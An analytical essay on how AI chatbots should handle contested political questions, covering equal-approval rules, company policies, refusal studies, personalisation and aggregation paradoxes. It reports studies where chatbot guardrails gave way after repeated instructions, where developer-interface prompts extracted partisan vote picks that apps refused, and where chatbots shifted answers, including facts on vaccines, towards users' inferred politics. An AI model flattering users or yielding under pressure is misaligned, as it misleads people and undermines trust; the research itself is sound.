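Another objection is that real conflicts are rarely between equals. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and others have argued that treating the powerful and the oppressed alike simply preserves the status quo. Stray and colleagues give three replies:

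- Groups with less power are often minorities, and equal approval helps minorities. If one side has 20% of the public and the other has 80%, each member of the smaller side counts four times as much.
- Favouring one side, even the weaker one, would probably drive the other away from the common source.
- People often disagree about which side has more power.

The second and third replies are stronger than the first because the smaller side is not always the weaker one. Employers, for instance, are fewer than their staff but usually richer. The researchers acknowledge that equal approval may sometimes be the wrong measure and leave those cases to later work.

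They also do not want every model to follow the rule. They accept good arguments for models built for activism, and say only that society needs several widely trusted models. Stray argues that default answers should follow the rule because a company can't work out the correct position on every dispute in every country. His example is Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought over. He cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which models' answers depended on whether she asked in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

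### What the companies say they want

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes aims close to Stray's. The company wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. It wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Claude should also be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in ways that side would "recognize and support", and this is nearly what Stray would ask survey participants.

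On facts, however, Anthropic's standard differs from his. Claude should be accurate and comprehensive on any topic, and should try to represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. There is an empirical consensus that vaccines do not cause autism, so Claude should say so even to users who dislike the answer. Economists disagree about whether a minimum wage reduces employment, and Claude should report that disagreement. But under one of the character traits Anthropic has used in training, Claude presents objective data without suggesting that the user needs to change their mind.

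The phrase "moral consensus" is harder to apply. It presumably means agreement among the general public, since nobody can say who the moral experts are. If so, Claude would treat a moral question differently when public opinion changed, just as a model following Hand's political criterion would have changed its verdict on divorce.

These standards apply to Anthropic's own platforms. Businesses that use Claude through its programming interface may configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to make all its other guidance consistent with it. The company warns that Claude may not always live up to the document, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

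OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) said that ChatGPT should be "objective by default", especially where political or cultural viewpoints compete. Stray thinks the word "objectivity" is too vague to be useful. But OpenAI also said that its goal "isn't to offer a single answer" but to help users explore several perspectives, which is closer to Stray's view than the word suggests. Users can change ChatGPT's tone and style, though OpenAI says that these controls "don't change the facts". *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), also from OpenAI, added that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction.

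OpenAI kept the objective default when it reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America, users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. A user who merely sounds conservative should therefore get the same facts as anyone else, including unwelcome ones. The new text also includes a passage, quoted by Mowshowitz, against a model privately deciding "what future society should choose". That is a reason to avoid verdicts on value questions, though the passage is about human agency in general. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

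In an earlier version of the Spec, from February 2025, OpenAI called for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. Stray counts a viewpoint as significant if many people hold it, or perhaps if it has consequences for many people. A claim that millions believe but no reliable source supports would therefore meet his test but not OpenAI's. In practice, both companies side with the best-supported answer on settled facts and are closer to Stray on values.

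### Withholding approval

A side can change which answer the rule chooses by changing its ratings. Suppose someone adds a fifth reply about the minimum wage that leans towards supporters of the rise. If both sides rated it honestly, supporters would give it 0.8 and opponents 0.55, so the balanced answer, which both sides rate 0.7, would still win.

Now suppose that 60% of supporters mark the balanced answer "disagree" when they agree with it. Their average falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and the gap between the sides grows from zero to 0.3. The leaning reply has a gap of only 0.25, so it wins, and supporters get a more favorable answer by objecting to one they thought was fair. Opponents could bring back the balanced answer by marking the leaning reply down to 0.3, but the ratings would then be a poor measure of what either side thought.

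Someone paid to take a single survey has little reason to do any of this, but an organised campaign might if it knew a company was tuning a popular chatbot on the ratings.

A side can also get a more favourable answer without being dishonest, if it is harder to please. Suppose that opponents of the rise distrust AI and rate every reply 0.2 lower than they otherwise would. The balanced answer now scores 0.7 from supporters and 0.5 from opponents. A reply that leans towards opponents, which would have scored 0.6 and 0.8, now scores 0.6 from each side and wins.

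A company could correct for this by comparing a side's rating of each reply with its rating of a reply written entirely for that side. In the example, supporters rate the balanced answer 0.7 and the reply that argues only for the rise 0.9. Opponents rate the balanced answer 0.5 and the reply that argues only against the rise 0.7. Each side loses 0.2 with the balanced answer, so it would be chosen again. Stray and colleagues also calculate these losses, but they use them to measure how tempted people would be to switch to a model that agreed with them. The correction would not stop deliberate withholding, since a campaign could give its own side's reply the highest possible rating.

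Psychologists have repeatedly found a hostile media effect, in which people with strong opinions see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Stray asked one of Meta's small Llama models whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, and got three kinds of answer. One leaned towards no, another was that the evidence suggested it might be, and the third set out arguments for each position. He thought the third was probably the right default, but that perhaps only 20% of each side would approve of it. An answer with so little approval might still be the most neutral one available, but it would not give the two sides a source they both trusted. However, in their 2026 study, Stray and colleagues found at least one fairly well-liked answer for every issue they tested.

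### Who counts as a side?

Someone has to decide which groups' approval to measure. Stray thinks a survey can handle only a few groups, perhaps three to five. An answer that covered every position would also be too long to read.

Stray and colleagues suggest finding the sides from data on public opinion. Under one method, a model that presents *k* sides is sure to represent any like-minded group with at least 1/*k* of the population. With three to five sides, a group would need between a third and a fifth of the population to be certain of a place. The advantage is that nobody at the company has to judge whether a group's opinions are reasonable. But someone still has to choose the number of sides, how alike people must be to form a group, and which population to survey, since Texans and Swedes would divide into different sides on gun control.

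Stray warns that an adversary could also game the method by making a position look more popular than it is, perhaps by planting text in a model's training data. He and his colleagues would exclude some positions, such as incitement to imminent violence, however many people held them.

### When one side is wrong about the facts

If a view's significance depends on how many people hold it, a model may have to include a false belief in its answer once that belief becomes popular. Stray thinks it would be tiresome for a model to hedge every time someone asks about the shape of the Earth, because the answer is so well supported. But if the user believes the Earth is flat, he would include the best arguments for that view, because leaving them out would be disrespectful and the arguments for a round Earth should be more convincing. He suggests that perhaps everyone should see the flat-earth arguments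 if a major policy debate came to depend on the question.

So the right answer would vary with the user and the political situation, even though the facts stayed the same. It would also be odd for a model to treat the shape of the Earth as more open once enough people were wrong about it. This view is close to Hand's behavioural criterion, under which any question that people dispute is open, and it faces the same objection about the Holocaust. Stray could reply that presenting an argument is not the same as endorsing it, and that a model may also explain why the argument fails. But the believers would have to accept an answer that included that explanation as fair.

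Vaccines are a more realistic case. Suppose a reply stating plainly that vaccines do not cause autism scores 0.9 with people who accept this and 0.2 with people who doubt it, while a reply treating the matter as open scores 0.6 with both groups. Under the rule, the model would give the second reply, which is false balance.

Stray and colleagues limited their study to value questions, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and excluded factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They hypothesise that the rule would still push models towards accuracy, because people will mark down an answer they find misleading, but they leave this for future research to test. They also suspect that most disputes over facts are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. As indirect support, they cite a 2025 study by Martel and colleagues, which found that political motives help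 crowdsourced fact-checking.

Even if people who accept the evidence on vaccines resented false balance enough to rate the second reply 0.3 instead of 0.6, its gap would be 0.3, still far smaller than the plain reply's 0.7. For an accurate answer to win, the doubters would also have to think it fair, perhaps because it explained their worries sympathetically before showing why the evidence is against them. If that reply scored 0.8 and 0.55, its gap would be 0.25 and it would win narrowly. The hypothesis therefore holds only if doubters will approve of an answer that tells them they are wrong. Some probably would, especially if asked only whether it represents their view fairly, but those who see the correction itself as unfair would not.

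A company could base the factual part of an answer on evidence and use both sides' approval only to choose how to present the values. On the minimum wage, the model would report that economists disagree, whether or not either side approved, and the company would use the two sides' ratings to choose how the model describes the trade-off between pay and jobs. The company would then have to decide which facts were settled, and people who disagreed with its decision could fairly object that nobody had asked for their approval.

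## The view that no single answer should serve everyone

Maximum equal approval still produces one default answer for everyone. Three other proposals give up on a single answer. In the first, a model shows who believes what and leaves the conclusion to the reader. In the second, it declines political questions. In the third, users choose a model that shares their outlook, or adjust one until it does. None of these requires a divided public to accept the same verdict, but they fail in different ways.

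### A map of opinion

*AI Is Not Your Friend* (Caulfield, 2025) proposes that chatbots should give "no answers from nowhere". Mike Caulfield, who studies how people judge what they read online, was writing soon after OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. He thinks the bigger mistake is building chatbots that offer opinions at all, which reducing the flattery would not fix. Under his rule, a model would tie every judgement to identifiable people or publications and show where they agree and disagree. Someone who asked it to judge a haiku would learn how a formalist and an experimental poet would each see the poem, with links to examples of each.

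Caulfield compares opinionated chatbots to turn-by-turn navigation. Drivers who follow the directions reach their destination, but after years in a city they may still not know its layout. A map takes more effort to use but lets them find routes that nobody suggested.

On the minimum wage, such a model would attribute the job losses to Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez and the near-zero estimate to Dube and Lindner, and explain which choices of method divide them. This answer is balanced, and the names let a reader check it. Mapping views this way needn't create false balance. On vaccines and autism, the model would show that nearly all specialists hold the same view. This approach also seems to suit what people want. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that Americans who discuss politics with Claude mostly get information from it, not recommendations.

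But to map a debate as Caulfield wants, a model has to identify the points on which "people in the know" agree, so a company has to decide who those people are. Critics found the same difficulty in Hand's epistemic criterion. Models also use different sources. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models searched for, read and cited on the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok favoured the New York Times while Claude relied on Wikipedia. Two maps of the same race could therefore differ even if neither was deliberately slanted. Readers can see which sources a map includes, but not which ones the model passed over.

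### Declining political questions

A company whose chatbot declines political questions avoids taking sides in front of hundreds of millions of people, and many of them might approve. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. Few Americans would have missed the answers in 2026, because only 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*.

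In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, the political scientist Joan Timoneda (2026) describes choosing how a model should respond as a trade-off. If it answers directly, anyone can quote the answer as the company's position. If it agrees with each user, it tells different people different things, which looks like manipulation once they notice. Refusing avoids both problems but makes the model less useful.

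The loss is serious when a model refuses too broadly. A model that declined all questions about the minimum wage could not tell a worker what the legal minimum is. One that avoided vaccines because they have become political would withhold a settled fact from the parents who most need it. A narrower rule, under which a model discusses the issues but won't recommend a candidate, avoids most of this loss. ChatGPT already behaves much like this. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton study of 160 users just before the midterms, found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

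Chatbots can also refuse some users more often than others. Timoneda cites research by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. In his own experiment, scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Google's Gemma took no position with anyone, while Claude took one with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Timoneda counts a reply that lays out the arguments without taking a position as a refusal. Many of the users counted as refused may therefore have received a balanced answer, though a user in that position can't tell whether the model gave others a verdict.

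### Seven chatbots take two political quizzes

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, tested how reliably chatbots refuse to answer political questions. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, they gave seven chatbots two quizzes that place people on a political scale. Five were mainstream products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama. The other two, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search, came from conservative social media companies.

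The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, on subjects from globalisation to abortion, and respondents mark how far they agree with each. Pew's Political Typology Quiz has 16 questions and sorts people into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each chatbot for a sense of its preferences and told it to choose one of the listed options. If it declined, they repeated the instruction up to five times. They asked every question three times, each in a new chat, and used the most common answer.

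Most of the guardrails gave way after one or two repetitions. Only Gemini consistently refused, saying that an AI has no political beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly chose an option and always added context about the debate, whereas Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often and sometimes said it was picking an option arbitrarily because the researchers insisted. Nearly all the chatbots did stay neutral when asked in the Pew quiz to rate the two parties from 0 to 100, either giving both 50 or declining, but Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70.

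Brookings also compared the results with a 2024 study by David Rozado to see whether the chatbots had shifted with the change of government in Washington. The mainstream ones still leaned left when they answered, except Grok, which its owner had been retuning. Grok had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

The two conservative chatbots differed from each other. Arya scored as the most conservative on both quizzes, but its answers to the same question varied 42.5% of the time, and it sometimes garbled the options into strings such as "agreeStrongly". Truth Search, which runs on the search engine Perplexity, cited only a handful of conservative outlets, often on unrelated subjects, and still scored as liberal. This suggests a problem for Caulfield's proposal, since the sources a chatbot lists may have little to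 do with how it reached its answer.

Quizzes that force a model to choose from a list reveal little about what people see in ordinary use, and Brookings acknowledges that they oversimplify political beliefs. Newer tests still show large differences between companies. In a 2026 Washington Post test, Gemini gave arguments from both left and right in more than 90% of its answers, while OpenAI's model gave one-sided left-leaning answers in 80%, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fell in between, giving both sides in 57% of cases.

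A refusal can also depend on how a user reaches the model. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo used developer interfaces to ask OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them not to hedge. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time, GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time, and the two agreed in fewer than 10% of races. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026). A company can therefore decline to take sides in its own app while a business that builds on the same model passes the model's partisan picks on to voters.

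### Models that share the user's outlook

Few people think it wrong to choose a newspaper for its politics, and choosing a chatbot that way is arguably no different. A user could pick a partisan model such as Arya, or tell a general-purpose one to argue from her own values.

The best argument for this view is that people may trust a model more if it shares their politics. Conservatives sceptical of vaccines might have accepted advice from Shulman's conservative-built model but dismissed the same advice from a model they thought served their opponents. On value questions, a model that shares the user's values could also be more useful than a neutral one. Someone who has already decided that higher pay matters more than the lost jobs may want help making that case rather than another summary of the trade-off.

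One argument for variety comes from democratic theory. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley contrasts a pluralist democracy, which lets people with very different values live together without overrunning one another, with a homogenising one, which looks for the values of the good majority and imposes them on everyone. He imagines a town that votes on everything built there. If 80% of its people are Catholic and 10% are Muslim, the Muslims will probably never get a mosque. For this reason, Masley objects to demands that every model represent majority opinion.

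On this view, a common source of answers would spread one set of values and one set of mistakes to everyone, and leave people no rival to check it against. Whoever ran it would also have great power because, as Timoneda notes, nobody outside the company has a check on a model's political content. If several models were widely used, people could at least notice a bad change to one by comparing it with the others.

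Masley is not arguing for partisan models, though. More Americans have a favourable than an unfavourable opinion of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, and Masley is glad that the main chatbots' answers contradict that favourable opinion. A model matched to Davis's admirers might not contradict it.

Brookings makes the opposing argument that training conservative alternatives would further polarise "an already siloed information ecosystem". Suppose that each side asked its own model how many jobs the last minimum-wage rise eliminated and got a different number. Without an agreed figure, the two sides could not begin to argue about whether the higher pay was worth the lost jobs. Both arguments can be right, because the pluralist one is mainly about values and the Brookings one is strongest on facts. The important questions are whether people would choose their models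 by party, and whether models that adapt to their users' values would still give everyone the same facts.

### Who uses which chatbot

So far there is little sign that Americans choose chatbots by party. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots, counting independents who lean towards each party. ChatGPT is the dominant product. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), from the same survey, reports that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Gemini, 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. The shares for the seven chatbots listed add up to 116%, though only 49% of adults use any, so the average user has tried more than two.

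EMI Research Solutions' *From I've Heard of That to I Use It* (2025) found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had used ChatGPT in the previous 30 days, and that chatbot brands ranked in the same order of use in each political group. These figures don't rule out a partisan split in the use of smaller chatbots, and Grok is the obvious candidate for one.

OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later, according to Axios (2026). If people favored companies whose chatbots shared their outlook, Democrats would probably rate OpenAI higher, because its models lean left in most tests. People seem to be judging the company by something other than its chatbot's opinions.

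The chatbots may also differ less in conversation than Convovo's forced choices suggest. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* reports that John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times compared them with tens of thousands of real survey responses. He found that Grok guides people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guide them towards the centre-left. All of them draw people in from the extremes on their own side. On this evidence, a conservative who moved from ChatGPT to Grok would get different nudges, but not towards the far right.

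### What personalisation does to a model's independence

The same chatbot can also give people different answers if it adapts to each of them. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested how adapting to a user affects a model. They gave nine models the same prompts with and without a short description of an invented user, including details such as age, income and personality. Another model then compared the two replies. If the description made no difference, the judging model would have rated the personalised reply higher on any given quality about 50% of the time.

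| Situation | Personalised reply more validating | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | Stronger: more accepting of the user's framing in only 27% of pairs |
| Judging who was at fault | 64% | Unchanged: 51% for framing, 50% for blame |
| Debate | Not measured | Weaker: more open to the user's opinion in 70% of pairs |

The models became warmer when given information about users, but this information made them yield more only in debates. Personalisation had no consistent effect on factual questions, where models changed correct answers when challenged whether or not they had information about the user.

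A political conversation can easily turn from something like advice into a debate, as when a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage and then argues against the reply. Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates with a single model. Giving the model the user's traits did not make it abandon its position significantly more often, but rebuttals based on personal experience did. A café worker who says she lost her job after the last rise might therefore be more likely to change the model's position than an economist who cites a table of estimates, although one lost job is much weaker evidence.

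Their invented users had no stated politics, so the study is only indirect evidence about models that match a user's party. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the politics it inferred from a user's stored statements, even on unrelated questions. In *AI Pandering* (2026), automated users with different politics talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting opinion in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to each side and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

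The effect on real people looks much smaller. In the Princeton study, each participant put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT account twice with its memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the participant's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone hardly changed. But the participants only asked set questions, whereas the automated users held whole conversations in character, and models concede more to the user as a conversation goes on. The Princeton figure is the better estimate of the effect on the answer to a single question, and probably understates the effect for someone who argues politics with a chatbot every evening.

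None of the Princeton participants had asked for a partisan answer, so even a small lean is hard to defend as their choice. Unlike someone who picks Arya and knows roughly what she is getting, a user whose chatbot has inferred her party from old conversations may mistake its emphasis for the neutral default.

Systems that adapt to a user's politics may change their answers on some factual questions but not others. In Timoneda's experiment, GPT took each user's side on abortion, but five of the six systems gave everyone the same answers on climate change and Nazism. Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. *AI Pandering* found that answers on vaccine safety shifted with the user, although the evidence there is about as strong as it is on climate change, so even answers about well-established facts can change. No comparable test has covered less famous facts, such as the estimated job losses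 from a minimum-wage rise. A company that wanted to match its users' values without changing the facts could run one fairly cheaply by asking for the same estimate from accounts with opposite politics and checking whether the number changes.

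## How many people a set of verdicts must displease

Giving up on a single answer makes most sense if a single answer would displease most people. That depends partly on how people react to verdicts and partly on how many people hold each answer. To isolate the second factor, this section assumes for now that a verdict displeases everyone who holds a different answer and nobody else.

### One question

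On a two-sided question such as the minimum wage, a verdict for the larger side displeases only a minority. When there are more than two answers, every possible verdict can displease most people. If the public splits into camps of 40%, 35% and 25%, the three possible verdicts displease 60%, 65% and 75%. This happens whenever every camp includes less than half the public.

Human origins are a real example. Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* reports a May 2024 poll in which 37% of Americans said God created humans in their present form within the past 10,000 years. Another 34% said humans evolved with God's guidance, and 24% said they evolved without it. A verdict for creation would contradict the beliefs of 58% of Americans, one for guided evolution 61%, and one for unguided evolution 71%.

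A model can displease fewer people by answering only part of the question. If it said that humans evolved, without mentioning God, it would contradict only the 37% of Americans who believe in creation. The evidence also supports this narrower verdict better, since fossils and genes show that humans evolved but can't rule out a God who guided the process. If the model added that God played a part, it would again agree with a majority, this time 71%. But only 34% of Americans hold both opinions, so the two verdicts together would contradict 61% of the public at least once.

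### Many questions

The many-verdicts claim, that most people will dislike at least one of a model's verdicts, can be true with much less disagreement over each verdict. Suppose a share *p* of the public agrees with any given verdict, and that people's opinions are independent, so knowing someone's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answers to the others. Then a share *p* × *p* agrees with two verdicts, and *p*ⁿ agrees with all of *n* verdicts. The remaining 1 − *p*ⁿ disagrees with at least one.

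Five verdicts that each please 55% of people therefore displease about 95% of people at least once. Four verdicts that each please 80% displease about 59% at least once. The table gives other cases.

| Share who agree with each verdict | Disagree with at least one of five | Disagree with at least one of twenty | Verdicts needed before most people disagree with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 95% | Nearly 100% | 2 |
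| 80% | 67% | 99% | 4 |
| 90% | 41% | 88% | 7 |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 14 |

Even a model that stuck to answers 95% of people accept would have contradicted a majority by its fourteenth verdict.

The result is very different if the people who agree with one verdict also agree with all the rest. Then each of the five verdicts displeases the same 45% of people, and each of the four displeases the same 20%, so further verdicts of the same kind would displease nobody new.

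Real populations usually fall between these two cases. People take cues from parties, churches and friends, so a person's opinion on abortion is a clue to her opinion on gun laws, but most people disagree with their side on at least one issue. Suppose half the public follows a party line on everything and the other half decides each question independently. If five verdicts each please 55% of both halves, then 45% of the party loyalists and 95% of the others will dislike at least one of the verdicts, which is 70% of the public. How closely opinions correlate varies by country. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) found a median correlation of 0.01 between people's social and economic positions across 96 countries, but 0.54 in the United States.

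Consistent opinions reduce the number of people displeased only if the verdicts follow the same pattern. In a country with two camps that disagree about everything, a model that always sides with the larger camp displeases only the smaller one, while a model that sides with each camp some of the time may look fairer but displeases everyone. A model that followed the evidence would probably displease everyone too, unless one camp happened to be right about everything.

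Something like this happened in Los Angeles County in 1990. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker studied the ballots of about 1.8 million voters there, including their votes on three environmental bond measures. The most popular combinations were yes to all three (26%) and no to all three (25%). But when each measure was counted separately, the county had approved two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters had chosen. Some of the others had abstained on a measure, so the share who voted against at least one result was somewhat below 94%.

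The ballot had 28 statewide propositions, and none of these voters was on the county's winning side on all of them. This is not very surprising, because if each voter had an independent 60% chance of agreeing with each result, we would expect only about one perfect match among 1.8 million people. Between 7% and 16% of voters also abstained on each proposition, and anyone who abstained once could not match the full set.

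Brams and colleagues also describe a cleaner case from Congress. In 1993 the House of Representatives passed President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), but only 18% of members voted for both. Only Democrats voted for the budget, whereas 75% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats voted for NAFTA. About 82% of members were therefore on the losing side at least once, compared with an expected 73% if the two votes had been independent.

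### Disagreeing with most of the verdicts

Disagreeing with most of a model's verdicts is more serious than disagreeing with one in twenty. It also becomes less common as the number of verdicts grows, provided that people's opinions on different questions are independent and a majority supports each verdict. When 55% of people agree with each verdict, about 41% disagree with at least three out of five, but only about 24% disagree with at least 26 out of 51. Someone who asks a model enough questions will almost certainly find a verdict she rejects, but she will probably agree with most of them.

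Without independence, most people can disagree with most of the verdicts even when every verdict has majority support. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed this out in 1976. Here is an example with five people and three questions:

| Person | Raise the minimum wage? | Tax carbon? | Tighten gun laws? | Verdicts the person disagrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Ben | No | No | No | 2 |
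| Carl | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Dina | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
| Erik | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
| **Majority verdict** | Yes | No | Yes | |

Three of the five people support each verdict. Dina and Erik support all three, and the third supporter is Ana on the minimum wage, Ben on carbon and Carl on guns. So Ana, Ben and Carl, a majority of the five, each disagree with two of the three verdicts.

The opposite verdicts would do better by this measure. A model that said no to the minimum-wage rise, yes to the carbon tax and no to tighter gun laws would agree with Ana, Ben and Carl on two questions each. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) show in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* that, in a similar example, a majority would vote for the full set of unpopular answers over the full set of popular ones.

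A less drastic remedy is to depart from the majority on only some questions. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) counts a person as a supporter of a set of answers if she agrees with more than half of them, and as an opponent if she disagrees with more than half. It proves that some set always matches the majority on more than half the questions and has no more opponents than supporters. In the example, the model could change its verdict on the minimum wage to no. Ana would then disagree with all three verdicts, but the other four people would each agree with two, even though the total number of agreements would fall from nine to eight.

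However, this would be a strange way to choose an answer. Although most people favored raising the minimum wage, the model's verdict would be against it because of their views on carbon and guns.

Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that the paradox cannot arise if at least three-quarters of people agree with the verdicts on average, because those who disagree with most of the verdicts then cannot be a majority. If more than half the people each disagreed with more than half the verdicts, more than a quarter (half of a half) of all the individual reactions would be disagreements, and average agreement would be below three-quarters. Average agreement in the example is 60%, which is below that threshold.

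Wagner was writing about majority votes, but the counting works for any set of verdicts, including ones a model reached by weighing evidence. He generalised the rule in *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* (1984). If average agreement is at least 1 − *αβ*, then no more than a share *β* of people can disagree with more than a share *α* of the verdicts. Setting *α* and *β* to one half gives the original rule. To be sure that no more than 10% of people disagreed with most of its model's verdicts, a company would need average agreement of at least 95%.

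Contested questions rarely produce agreement of even 75%. In *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002) analysed exit polls on 51 California propositions from 1978 to 2000, mostly the more controversial ones, and found that voters were on the winning side about 60% of the time. With average agreement that low, as many as 80% of voters could, by Wagner's rule, have been on the losing side most of the time.

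The rest of the study suggests that nothing so extreme happened. White voters won about 62% of the time and black, Latino and Asian American voters 59–60%, after adjusting for other differences between voters. Even people with the least favourable combination of characteristics won 54% of the time. The main exception was a small set of propositions aimed at racial and ethnic minorities, on which Latino voters won only about 40% of the time. These are group averages, and pollsters questioned different people at each election, so Hajnal and colleagues could not count how many individuals usually lost. But if a large part of the public had consistently lost because of its race, income or party, the averages would have shown it.

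### When majority verdicts contradict one another

Majority verdicts can also be inconsistent, a problem studied as judgment aggregation. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so each condition has a two-thirds majority, yet all three employees vote against giving up the rise. A model that sided with the majority on every question would say that all the conditions hold but that the employees should keep the rise, so a consistent model has to contradict the majority at least once. List and Pettit proved that no method that counts everyone equally and decides every question by the same rule can always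 turn people's consistent opinions into a complete and consistent set of collective ones. Majority verdicts do stay consistent if an odd number of people can be ordered in a single line so that, on every question, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. Numerical estimates can have a similar problem. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) shows that taking the median or average of experts' estimates for each quantity separately can violate a constraint that all the experts accept.

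On political questions that mix facts and values, majority opinions can be inconsistent when taken together. One majority may think that raising the minimum wage would eliminate few jobs, another that raising it would be worthwhile if it eliminated few jobs, and a third that the government shouldn't raise it. A model that gave verdicts on all three questions would have to displease at least one of these majorities or contradict itself.

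### What the arithmetic leaves out

A model that follows the evidence need not side with the majority on every question. In the country with two camps that disagree about everything, suppose the camps make up 55% and 45% of the public and the evidence favours the smaller camp on three questions out of five. Then 55% of people would disagree with most of the model's verdicts, without any paradox. Someone who wants models to give the best-supported answer would accept this, but it means polls on individual questions don't set an upper limit on how many people such a model would displease.

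People also care about some issues far more than others, and simple counts ignore this. Suppose a model gives ten verdicts, seven of which please 90% of people and three of which please 50%. Average agreement is 78%, so by Wagner's three-quarters rule most people can't disagree with most of the verdicts. But if everyone gives the three divisive questions half the total weight, weighted agreement is only 70%. Baharav and colleagues proved that the rule still works with weights, even when each person chooses their own, but the model would need 75% weighted agreement for the same guarantee. A company could therefore find that its model agreed with most people on most questions while a majority still felt it was wrong about the issues that mattered to them.

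The relevant number of verdicts is the number each person reads. A model may be able to answer thousands of contested questions, but someone who asks it about two in a year has only two chances to disagree. Those two are unlikely to be a random sample, since people probably ask more often about subjects they already care about.

Finally, a person can disagree with a verdict without being annoyed by it. In the earlier example, each verdict pleases 55% of people. If only one in five of those who disagree is annoyed, each verdict annoys 9% of the public instead of 45%. If the reactions are also independent, five verdicts annoy about 38% of people at least once, instead of 95%, and it takes eight to annoy a majority. In practice, people annoyed by one verdict are probably more likely to be annoyed by the next, so it would take more than eight.

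## How people of different politics rate AI answers

To find out how many people would resent a chatbot giving them an answer they disagree with, researchers can show people AI answers and ask what they think of them. Opinion polls show only how many people disagree with the answer.

### Eight answers to every question

Stray and colleagues tested their rule of maximum equal approval on 7,434 Americans recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They chose 20 issues that depend on values, including abortion, gun control and a $15 minimum wage, and found ten questions on each. Nearly all the questions came from Reddit posts, because people rarely word questions as carefully as pollsters do. Some were neutral, such as "Should Abortion be legal?" Others implied an opinion, such as "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?"

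The researchers then collected eight answers of about 150 words each to every question, 1,600 in all. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length and ended with the trade-off between them.

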